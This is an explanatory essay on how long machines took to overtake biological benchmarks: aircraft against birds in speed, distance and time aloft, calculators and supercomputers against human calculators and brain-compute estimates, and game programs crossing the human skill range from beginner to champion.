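A Japanese Tachikawa Ki-77 covered 16,435 km in July 1944 by flying circuits over Manchuria. The first aeroplane to fly further than the godwit between two places was a US Navy Neptune, which flew 18,084 km from Perth, Australia, to Columbus, Ohio, in autumn 1946. The overtaking time is 40.5 years if circuits count, or 42.8 years if only flights between two places do.

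The bird record has risen within the past twenty years. The longest flight tracked by 2007 was about 11,700 km, also by a godwit. An Italian crew flew 12,936 km in circuits in August 1939, and an American B-29 flew 12,740 km from Guam to Washington in November 1945. A historian writing in 2010 would have put both overtaking dates earlier, because nobody had yet tracked the longer bird flight that now holds the record.

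The longest flight in the distance records is Steve Fossett's 41,467 km in 2006, about three times the godwit's. A flight ten times as long as the godwit's would go round the Earth more than three times. Journeys between two places can't reach that distance if measured by the shortest route, because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

### Time aloft

Ornithologists had long suspected that common swifts stay in the air for their whole nonbreeding season. *Annual 10-Month Aerial Life Phase in the Common Swift Apus apus* (Hedenström, Norevik and colleagues, 2016) reported the sensor measurements mentioned in the first section. The measurements covered 13 birds, some of them for two years in a row, according to Lund University. Three never landed in ten months, and the others never stopped for more than an hour or two at a time, according to Audubon. Young swifts may stay in the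 air for up to three years before they first try to breed, according to a 1956 book cited by Henningsson.

Swifts catch insects as they fly, so it is fair to compare them with aircraft that take on fuel or collect sunlight in the air. These are the longest flights of each kind:

| Aircraft | Year | Time aloft |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Impulse 2, solar-powered, one pilot | 2015 | 4.9 days |
| Voyager, two pilots, no refuelling | 1986 | 9.0 days |
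| Breitling Orbiter 3, balloon, two pilots | 1999 | 19.9 days |
| Cessna 172, two pilots, refuelled in flight | 1958–59 | 64.9 days |
| Zephyr, solar-powered, no crew | 2025 | 67.3 days |
| Common swift | | about 300 days |

The Cessna's pilots, Robert Timm and John Cook, refueled from a truck driving below them. Their record stood for 66 years. A Zephyr came within four hours of it in August 2022 before breaking up in the air, and another beat it in April 2025.

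Aeroplanes have therefore not yet matched the swift's time aloft, so the overtaking time is more than 122 years. The longest aeroplane flight lasted less than a quarter as long as the swift's. An uncrewed internet balloon operated by the company Loon did better, staying up for 312 days (slightly more than ten months) in 2019 and 2020, but balloons need no power to stay up.

Zephyr's progress is a poor guide to when an aeroplane will match the swift. Its record rose from 14 days in July 2010 to 67 in April 2025, or about 11% a year. At that rate, this would happen around 2039. But the record rose by only 1.4% a year between August 2022 and April 2025, and at that rate matching the swift would take more than a century.

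### The intervals from 1903

| Measure and benchmark | Overtaking date | Overtaking time | Ten times the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level speed, common swift (112 km/h) | May 1911 | 7.4 years | November 1947 (36.5 years) |
| Level speed, free-tailed bat (160 km/h, doubtful) | February 1912 | 8.2 years | August 1951 (39.5 years) |
| Aeroplane's level speed, peregrine's dive (389 km/h) | November 1923 | 19.9 years | by 1961 (38 years at most) |
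| Altitude, Rüppell's vulture (11,278 m) | July 1927 | 23.5 years | not reached (over 99 years) |
| Non-stop distance, bar-tailed godwit (13,560 km) | October 1946 | 42.8 years | not reached (over 80 years) |
| Time aloft, common swift (about ten months) | not reached | over 122 years | not reached |

Rocket planes set all three of the speeds in the last column.

### Predicting the tenfold time from early records

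Suppose that someone in April 1911 had known the swift's top speed and wanted to predict when aeroplanes would fly ten times as fast. The Wrights' first airspeed was about 50 km/h, and Leblanc's record, 7.3 years later, was 111.8 km/h. With the growth formula from the first section,

g = ln(111.8/50) / 7.3 ≈ 0.11

T = ln(10) / 0.11 ≈ 21 years

The forecast date for aeroplanes to reach ten times the swift's speed (1,120 km/h) is early 1932. By then the record was 656 km/h, a little under six times the swift's speed. Aeroplanes did not pass 1,120 km/h until 6 November 1947, more than 15 years later than forecast, when Chuck Yeager flew the Bell X-1 at 1,434 km/h.

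The same method gives very different forecasts when applied a year or two before or after 1911. Each row of this table uses the average growth rate from December 1903 to the date of the forecast.

| Date of forecast | Speed record | Growth rate *g* | Predicted date for 1,120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1910 | 77.6 km/h | 0.07 | late 1948 |
| April 1911 | 111.8 km/h | 0.11 | early 1932 |
| September 1913 | 203.9 km/h | 0.14 | mid-1925 |
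| September 1931 | 655.8 km/h | 0.09 | mid-1937 |
| April 1939 | 755.1 km/h | 0.08 | mid-1944 |

The forecast from 1910 is the best of the five, but only by luck. That July, Léon Morane raised the speed record by 37% in one flight, and updating the growth rate after that would have made the forecast worse. More data did not improve the forecasts until growth had slowed. Forecasts of AI that extrapolate from a few years of rapid progress run the same risk.

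Growth in speed slowed because flying faster took far more power. The cube law that limited record cars also applies to aircraft, though designers offset much of its effect by streamlining. In 1934 an Italian seaplane, the Macchi M.C.72, flew at 709 km/h with a 3,100-horsepower engine. It was 14 times as fast as the Wrights' aeroplane. By the cube law alone, that would have taken nearly 3,000 times the power, but the Macchi had only about 260 times as much. Its smooth body and single wing met much less air resistance for their size than the Wrights' two wings, struts and wires.

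An aeroplane of the same shape would have needed about 12,000 horsepower to go from 709 to 1,120 km/h, even without the extra resistance that builds up near the speed of sound. Sound travels at about 1,225 km/h at sea level and 1,060 km/h in the cold air where airliners fly, so the tenfold mark happened to fall in the range of speeds where aeroplanes meet the most difficulty. Propellers also lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which happens before the aeroplane gets there because the tips move faster.

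From September 1931 to April 1939 the record rose by less than 2% a year. Extrapolating from those years alone would have predicted 1,120 km/h for about 1960, 13 years too late. But German engineers were already building engines that did not need propellers. Scott's *Power to the People* dates the first turbojet flight to 27 August 1939, four months after the last piston-engined record before the war. In October 1941 a German rocket plane, the Messerschmitt Me 163, secretly reached 1,004 km/h, a third faster than that record.

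A propeller gives less thrust as the aeroplane speeds up, because the engine's power is roughly fixed and power is thrust times speed. A jet's thrust changes much less, so it delivers more useful power the faster it goes. A rocket also carries its own oxygen, so it can work at heights where the air is thin and resistance is low. The X-1's engine gave about 26,700 newtons of thrust. At Yeager's speed that November, 398 metres per second, that thrust amounts to 10.6 megawatts, or over 14,000 horsepower.

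A bomber carried the X-1 up and released it, rather than the X-1 taking off by itself. The first official record above 1,120 km/h came in November 1952, when a jet fighter, the F-86D Sabre, reached 1,124 km/h. By that stricter standard, the tenfold time is 41.5 years. No aeroplane with a piston engine and propeller, like the Wrights', has flown that fast in level flight. Steve Hinton Jr. set the official record for that type, 855 km/h, in 2017.

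The difficulty of flying near the speed of sound affects the tenfold time only because of the benchmark we chose. If we instead use the swifts' average speed in their social flights (75 km/h), aeroplanes overtook them in August 1909 and reached ten times that speed in April 1939, using a piston engine rather than a jet or rocket. The tenfold time drops to just under 30 years.

### Earlier flying machines

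Other flying machines came before the Wrights' aeroplane, and whether to count from one of them depends partly on the measure. The hot-air balloon of 1783 is a poor starting point for level speed because it drifted with the wind. Counting from it would make the overtaking time about 127 years.

There is little reason to exclude balloons from the comparison of altitude. Two German scientists reached 10,800 metres in a hydrogen balloon in 1901, less than 500 metres below the vulture's height. But no crewed balloon flew higher than the vulture until November 1927, when Hawthorne Gray of the US Army reached 13,222 metres and died after his oxygen ran out. Champion's seaplane had passed the vulture's height four months earlier. Counting from 1783, people took 144 years to fly higher than the vulture. Balloons that carried only instruments had reached about 15,000 metres by 1893, after 110 years.

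In 1848, the English engineer John Stringfellow ran a steam-powered model along a guide wire. It had a ten-foot wingspan and a six-pound engine. Scott calls this the first powered flight because witnesses swore that the model lifted the wire. Counting from that date, aircraft took about 63 years to surpass swifts in level speed. The better reason to exclude the model is the weak evidence that it supported its own weight. Its lack of a pilot is a poor reason, since the comparison is with birds.

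Samuel Langley's Aerodrome No. 5, another steam-powered model, has a stronger claim. In 1896 it flew for about 90 seconds, until it ran out of steam, and Scott calls it the first heavier-than-air craft to sustain flight. Counting from that flight gives 15 years. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal began making controlled glides in 1891, which gives about 20 years, but gliders lose height to maintain speed. A comparison that excludes the peregrine because gravity powers its dive should also exclude Lilienthal's gliders.

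The starting date can therefore be anywhere from 1783 to 1903, but most of the gain in speed came after 1903, partly because light engines had become available. The English inventor George Cayley wrote in 1809 that people would fly once they had an engine that produced more power for its weight than muscles do. For most of the century, steam engines with their boilers and water were too heavy. The Wrights calculated that they needed 8 or 9 horsepower from an engine of 180 pounds, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a lighter and more powerful one in a few weeks. French builders soon had Antoinette engines, first designed for boats, that produced at least 24 horsepower and weighed as little as 78 pounds. As with Benz's car, other people had already done much of the work on the engine.

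Much of an aircraft's speed comes from its engine. The fastest muscle-powered aircraft, Musculair 2, reached 44 km/h in 1985, less than half the speed of the swift.

### What birds still do better

In 2010, Henningsson listed things that birds did better than aircraft, including an eagle's landing, a hummingbird's hovering and the time a godwit can fly without refuelling. That July, a Zephyr aircraft stayed up for 14 days, three days longer than the godwit flight of 2022, though it collected solar energy on the way. Drones may also be overtaking birds at flying through clutter. In 2025, engineers at the University of Hong Kong reported a small drone that flew through unfamiliar, cluttered places at over 20 metres per second, but nobody seems to have timed a hawk and a drone on the same course. There is no agreed way to score landing on a branch, so we could not say when aircraft surpassed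 birds at it even if they had.

Small animals are still much better than small drones at flying a long way on little energy. A bat in Texas weighing about 12 grams flew 160 km in roughly four and a half hours with a transmitter on its back. The Black Hornet 4, a military helicopter drone weighing about 70 grams, can fly for around half an hour.

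## Calculating machines, computers and brains

Machines took about three centuries to overtake the best human calculators at addition, and within another two years they were thousands of times as fast. They improved much faster than cars and aeroplanes did after passing their benchmarks, because engineers replaced turning wheels with electronics at about that time. Supercomputers have since passed most estimates of a whole brain's computing rate, but that did not make them as capable as people.

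### Adding machines before electronics

Wilhelm Schickard, a professor at Tübingen, described a calculating machine in 1623, but no original survives. Blaise Pascal built the earliest surviving one in 1642, using interlocking wheels. Choosing between them changes the overtaking time by only 19 years. Counting from the Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device from about the first century BC that may have calculated astronomical dates and cycles, would add about 1,700 years. It could not add two numbers of a user's choosing, which is a fair reason to leave it out.

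Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that inventors built fewer than 100 working calculating machines before 1800. The first to sell in any number was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820. It could add, subtract, multiply and divide, but it was as big as an upright piano, and users had to set each number with levers. Nordhaus tried a version and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. Manufacturers had produced only about 500 by 1865, so clerks still did most of the world's arithmetic by hand.

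Machines with keys followed in the 1880s. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk who took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand took a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. The company was selling the machine and may have exaggerated, but the machine would still have been faster even if its real advantage was much less than sixfold. Machines had therefore overtaken an ordinary clerk by 1909 at the latest, 267 years after Pascal's machine.

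### The abacus contest of 1946

Expert human calculators were much harder to beat. In November 1946 the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* staged a contest in Tokyo between an abacus and an electric calculator. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, an abacus champion from the savings bureau of Japan's postal ministry, faced Private Thomas Wood, whom the Army had picked as its most expert calculator operator in Japan. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) gives the results.

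Matsuzaki won four of the five events: addition, subtraction, division and a mixed set of problems. In the addition event, each man had to add 50 numbers of three to six digits. Matsuzaki took about 75 seconds in each heat, and Wood took about two minutes. Wood won only multiplication, although Matsuzaki was faster in two of the three heats. In the other heat, Matsuzaki was slower and got two of the five problems wrong.

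Japan's abacus examiners told Kojima that a top-grade operator could add and subtract twice as fast as the best operator of an electric machine, however long the numbers were. In multiplication and division, the abacus was faster only up to about ten digits in total, and each further digit favoured the machine. This is probably because Wood had to key in every number, which limited how fast he could add. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 12 key presses but 36 products of single digits, so the machine does more of the work.

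The best abacus operators could work without an abacus, by picturing the beads. They are arguably a fairer biological benchmark than Matsuzaki, who used one. At a Tokyo contest in 1952, Yoshio Kojima added ten ten-digit numbers in his head in 13.6 seconds. That is over seven digits a second, compared with about two for Wood and his calculator.

Electronic computers were already far faster than all of them. The University of Pennsylvania had unveiled ENIAC, a room-sized machine with some 18,000 vacuum tubes, nine months before the Tokyo contest. It could do 5,000 additions a second, so it would have added Matsuzaki's 50 numbers in a hundredth of a second, about 7,500 times as fast as he did, although someone would first have had to punch them onto cards and feed them in. Even the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer completed in 1944, did about three additions a second, compared with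 Matsuzaki's one every second and a half.

Machines therefore took about 302 years to overtake people at addition, counting from Pascal's machine to the Mark I. Counting from ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, the time is zero, because ENIAC was far faster than any person from its first day. ENIAC did the same job as Pascal's machine, which is a reason to prefer the longer figure. But a forecaster who followed only electronic computers would have had no slower-than-human machines to extrapolate from.

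### From pencil and paper to supercomputers on one scale

Nordhaus wanted to compare machines from this whole history, including some that could only add and others that could simulate the weather, so he set the speed of hand calculation at 1. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two of them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power.

For the earliest machines he relied mainly on how long an addition took. For later ones he used formulas that combine several features, then standard sets of test programs. One of the formulas comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University:

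computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The denominator is an average time per operation, with additions counting seven times as much as multiplications. For the person just described, it is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. ENIAC took 0.0002 seconds to add and about 0.0028 to multiply, so its average was about 0.0005 seconds, roughly 30,000 times faster. The numerator reflects how much information each operation handles, and it varies much less from machine to machine.

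Chaining different measures together could let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague timed a Dell computer doing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, those times made the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The chained index had given 410 billion, which is very close given how many measures it linked.

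Nordhaus's medians for each period show how sudden the change was:

| Period | Computing power (hand calculation = 1) |
|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 6.5 |
| 1900–39 | 18 |
| 1940s | 1,700 |
| 1950s | 120,000 |
| 1970s | 75 million |
| 1990s | 40 billion |
| 2000–06 | 840 billion |

A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. From 1850 to 2006, computing power rose by a factor of about two trillion. The computing that a dollar could buy, after inflation, rose by a factor of seven trillion, and the computing that an hour's wages could buy rose by a factor of 73 trillion.

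The figures from before 1945 are rough, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Nordhaus rates a champion abacus operator at about 4.5 on his index, which implies that a typical machine of 1900–39 should have beaten Matsuzaki easily. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thinks machines had become a thousand times as fast as hand calculation before the war, whereas Nordhaus puts the gain at about ten times. Both agree that progress sped up sharply with electronics.

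Because of this break, the tenfold time depends heavily on which person we compare machines with. Typical machines were faster than a clerk with a pencil by the late nineteenth century but did not reach ten times the clerk's speed until the early twentieth, so the tenfold time was several decades. Matsuzaki was only a few times as fast as the clerk, but machines overtook him in 1944 and were thousands of times as fast as him by the end of 1945, so the tenfold time for him was under two years. It was this short because his speed happened to be near the top of what mechanical calculators could do, just below the jump to electronics.

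The growth formula from the first section gives a similar contrast. Between the late nineteenth century and 1900–39, computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 2.4% a year, at which a tenfold gain takes 96 years. Between the 1940s and the 1950s the rate was 47% a year, at which a tenfold gain takes about five years. A forecaster in 1939 who extrapolated from perfect records of mechanical calculators would have overestimated the time needed for a tenfold gain by a factor of about 20, the opposite error from that of the forecaster who extrapolated car speeds in 1899.

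### How many operations a second match a brain?

Arithmetic is a small part of what brains do. Several researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does, given the right program.

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second. He calculated that this was about a million times the capacity of the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers then used. The PDP-10 carried out a million instructions a second, so his estimate for the brain was equivalent to about 10^12 instructions a second.

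By 1998 he preferred to start from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did something similar. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

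The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. This is 100 times his estimate of 20 years earlier.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* and arrived at a wide range of estimates. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in when AI would match human abilities. He measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers in a form similar to scientific notation.

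Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. On the estimates he found most plausible, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. In a simple model, working out the effect of each signal takes about one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real effects are more complicated, so his range was 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought this would probably cover learning too, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add little.

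As a check, he looked at a program that sorted photographs into categories. It used about 10^10 operations a second to classify ten images a second, roughly as fast as people can. He guessed that fully human performance would need 100 times as many operations, and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, which is inside his main range, but he called these inputs "very made-up".

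Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling this up to the whole brain suggests 10^16 to 10^20 operations a second. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because such networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

The energy needed to erase information suggests a limit on how fast the brain can compute. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ideal computer erasing bits at that rate could do about 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The limit isn't strict, because a brain doesn't have to compute by erasing bits as ordinary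 computers do.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. These are estimates of what would suffice, and a better program than the brain's might need much less.

### When supercomputers passed each estimate

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. This table shows when a machine on the list first passed each value in Carlsmith's main range.

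| Operations per second | First machine to pass it | Year | Years since ENIAC (1945) | Years to the next tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 | 57 | 3 |
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 2005 | 60 | 3 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, United States | 2008 | 63 | 3 |
| 10^16 | K computer, Japan | 2011 | 66 | 7 |
| 10^17 | Summit, United States | 2018 | 73 | 4 |

The overtaking time is 63 years at Carlsmith's central estimate, but could be anywhere from 57 to 73. The benchmark is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but this changes the overtaking time by only 16 years because computers improved so quickly. By comparison, an error of 10 km/h in the speed of a swift changes an overtaking date by months. The tenfold time varies less, from three to seven years, because it depends on how fast computers were improving and hardly at all on which estimate is right.

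If the brain needs 10^21 operations a second, no supercomputer has matched it yet. China's LineShine, which led the TOP500 ranking in November 2026, performs 2.198 × 10^18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At the average growth rate since November 2006, the leading machine would reach 10^21 in about 2040. But the record has only doubled since the middle of 2022, and at that rate the leading machine would not reach 10^21 until the mid-2060s.

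But the list is becoming a worse guide to the most powerful computers. Only 27 systems joined it in November 2026, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. AI programs also rarely need 64-bit numbers. On a test that allows less precise arithmetic, the American supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10^19, over nine times its usual score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

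Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. He wrote in 1998 that in a decade the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain, and on his own estimate they were by 2005. He also expected a home computer to do so before 2030. In 2020, Carlsmith cited a $10,000 chip that performed up to 10^14 operations a second.

### Energy

By most estimates, brains still use less energy per operation than computers. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 operations a second uses 0.02 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The most efficient supercomputer on the June 2026 list performed 73.28 billion operations a second per watt, which is about 14 picojoules per operation, or nearly 700 times as much as the brain.

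The comparison with 64-bit arithmetic puts the computer at a disadvantage, since nobody thinks a signal between neurons is that precise. If El Capitan drew the same power in the less precise test as in the standard one, it used about 1.8 picojoules per operation, or 90 times the brain's figure. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips have a rated peak of roughly 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers at about a kilowatt. That is 0.1 picojoules per operation, only about five times the brain's figure, although a peak rating for the chip alone understates the energy a whole system uses in practice.

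The answer also depends on where the brain falls in Carlsmith's range. If it performs 10^13 operations a second, it uses 2 picojoules for each, and El Capitan is already more efficient. At 10^17, the brain is some 9,000 times as efficient as El Capitan. At the central estimate, machines have not yet overtaken the brain, so we know only a lower limit on the interval, which is over 80 years counted from ENIAC.

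Machines surpassed the brain's energy efficiency at plain arithmetic long ago. Matsuzaki's brain used about 1,500 joules during his 75 seconds of addition, or 30 joules per number added. ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, so it also used about 30 joules per addition. A modern supercomputer uses about two trillion times less energy per addition.

The remaining gap may not matter much in practice. Even at 14 picojoules per operation, performing 10^15 operations a second takes about 14 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.40 an hour, less than most people's wages.

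### The intervals for calculation and computing

| Measure and benchmark | Start | Overtaking date | Tenfold date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, clerk with a pencil | 1642 | by 1909 (267 years at most) | by 1939 (several decades) |
| Addition, abacus champion | 1642 | 1944 (302 years) | 1945 (under 2 years) |
| Addition, abacus champion, electronic machines only | 1945 | 1945 (0 years) | 1945 (0 years) |
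| Operations per second, brain at 10^15 | 1945 | 2008 (63 years) | 2011 (3 years) |
| Energy per operation, brain at 10^15 | 1945 | probably not reached (over 80 years) | not reached |

### Why matching the brain's computing rate was not enough

In 2008 Roadrunner could perform as many operations a second as Carlsmith thinks a brain needs, but no program then available could have used it to hold a sensible conversation or tidy a kitchen. Programs that could talk fluently about almost anything reached the general public in 2022, 14 years later. The delay was 20 years if a brain needs 10^13 operations a second, and four years if it needs 10^17.

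Operations per second are only one of the things a machine needs to perform a skill. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), mentions several others. A computer has to store the data it needs and move it to its processors in time, or they sit idle. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, could not store all the connection strengths in his brain simulation, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Above all, someone has to find the right program, and Carlsmith warned that this could be very hard even with enough hardware.

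Moravec thought that hardware was the main obstacle. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 AI researchers were stuck with machines that ran about a million instructions a second, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful. He did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available at low cost. On this view, the date that matters is when brain-scale computing became cheap enough for ordinary researchers, around 2020, and the delay almost disappears.

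The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in an exchange with Moravec published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If progress depended on the computer a typical researcher had, Hanson asked, why not fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec maintained that computing power set the pace of AI at the time.

Methods also seem to have mattered. Carlsmith's report estimates that training ResNet-152, an image-recognition program introduced in 2015, took about 10^19 operations. Seven years earlier, Roadrunner could have done that in about three hours at full speed. Moravec could fairly reply that researchers needed cheap computers to try out the many designs that led to ResNet-152, but training the final design did not require a faster machine than Roadrunner.

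Brains show the same gap between a component and a skill. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, Matsuzaki's brain had a computing rate some 200 billion times ENIAC's rate of addition, yet ENIAC added 7,500 times as fast as he did. Evolution had organised nearly all of his brain's capacity for other work. Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that advancing computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands and movement and social life on the peaks. When computers surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, people called them "giant brains", though they could do almost nothing else that a brain does.

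The date when hardware matches a brain's computing power is therefore a poor guide to when AI will match a person at a particular task. AI could do so earlier, because a program designed for one task may need far less computing than a brain does, as ENIAC did for addition.

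## Game-playing programs and the width of the human range

Programs took about two decades to go from beginner to strong professional at StarCraft, and three to five decades to go from beginner to champion at Go, draughts and chess. These are among the best-documented crossing times for skills considered intellectual. They count against a popular argument that AI will go from the level of the least intelligent person to that of the most intelligent in almost no time, though progress in games may have been slow for reasons that do not apply to AI in general.

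### From the village idiot to Einstein

The argument grew out of *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people only deal with other people. In his lectures he drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. Both humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought that their brains differed by a few "engine tweaks" at most. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

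Yudkowsky was measuring the distance between brain designs, and he didn't estimate in the essay how many years AI would take to cover it. But people soon attached a claim about time to the drawing. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) recalls that many prominent people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, voiced the idea that AI would go from subhuman to superhuman extremely quickly because human brains are so alike. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If AI reached the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimpanzee's in 2030, it might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the gap.

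Unlike the claim about distance, the claim about time assumes that if two designs are similar, engineers who have built the worse one need little further work to build the better one. Brain anatomy can't show whether this is true, but the history of programs that have gone from beginner to champion is some evidence.

### Crossing times in five games

AI Impacts collected that history, mostly in short pages from October 2020. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) covers draughts. Katja Grace, the project's co-founder, covered Go, and her colleague Rick Korzekwa covered StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time without seeing the whole map. Jeopardy! is an American television quiz.

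| Game | First program | Beginner's level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | 1968 | by 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 21 years |
| Jeopardy! | unknown | unknown | 2011 | at least 10 years, partly a guess |

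The early dates are the least certain. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his draughts program on television in February 1956, and a later history of the game describes the program as easily beating novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called a former Connecticut champion. Nealey did not win that title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. But he was not a beginner, so the program had passed beginner level by 1962.

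*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on even less evidence. Nobody seems to have recorded how well the first Go program played. Early programs did not play in human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and the estimates of their strength are informed guesses, some by David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go. Grace infers from these guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. They may have done so much earlier, which would lengthen the time they took to cross the human range.

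An older AI Impacts page gives chess about 40 years instead of 49. It relies on a chart by L. Stephen Coles that shows programs climbing from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800. Coles drew the chart before Deep Blue's victory, so its last few years were a projection, though a fairly accurate one. The 49-year figure relies on a graph by Moravec that gives no sources. Sources also disagree about the first program. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* says Alan Turing published one in 1951 that could play a full game, but *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) says it could not. Turing had to work out its moves by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes each.

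For StarCraft, both the start and end dates are doubtful. Korzekwa (2020) based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought that beating a new player had been possible from the beginning. The end date is based on DeepMind's AlphaStar beating MaNa, a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. That puts AlphaStar at a high professional level but not above the best player, and it would compare less well if it were limited to giving commands at human speed. The interval also covers two different games, since AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010.

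The end of the draughts interval is debatable too. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without having beaten him in a match. If that doesn't count, the next firm date is 2007, when Chinook's developers proved that a program could play from the opening position without ever losing (Geller, 2007, *Checkmate for checkers*). The crossing time could then be as long as 51 years.

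The estimate for Jeopardy! rests largely on a guess. IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011, two or three years after IBM's programs had reached the level of weaker champions. AI Impacts guesses that the gap between a beginner and the best player is at least four times as large as the gap between weaker champions and the best player, so crossing it would take a decade or more at the same pace. Grace had earlier estimated about two decades for backgammon.

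These errors are too small to turn decades into days. The choice of starting level matters more. A beginner at chess is someone who has just learned the rules, so almost any program that makes legal moves is already in the human range. For AI, we may care more about how long programs take to go from the level of a competent professional to that of the best player in the world. In chess, the program Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, so this took 14 years if it ended with Deep Blue's match in 1997, or 23 if it ended in 2006. In Go it took 19 months, from October 2015, when AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, to May 2017, when it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

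Progress in Go can look even faster than that. Alexander, who had once found the quick-crossing argument convincing, supported it with the story of Handtalk, the best Go program of 1997, which needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. Nineteen years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. But the child Handtalk played was already a strong player. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) describes prize contests of this kind, in which programs faced young trainees rated at about 6 dan, a very strong amateur level. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan for the best amateurs. If each stone of head start makes up for one rank, Handtalk played at about 6 kyu and had already climbed 24 of the 36 ranks between a beginner and a top amateur.

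### After programs passed the best players

Elo ratings make it possible to say how far ahead the programs then went. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected share of the points (one for a win, half for a draw) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902, which was 51 points above Kasparov's best. With *D* = 51 the formula gives an expected score of 0.57, or about 57 points from 100 games against Kasparov at his peak. By July 2020 the best program was 676 points above the human record, and the expected score had risen to 98 out of 100. These figures are approximate because programs' ratings are based mainly on games against other programs.

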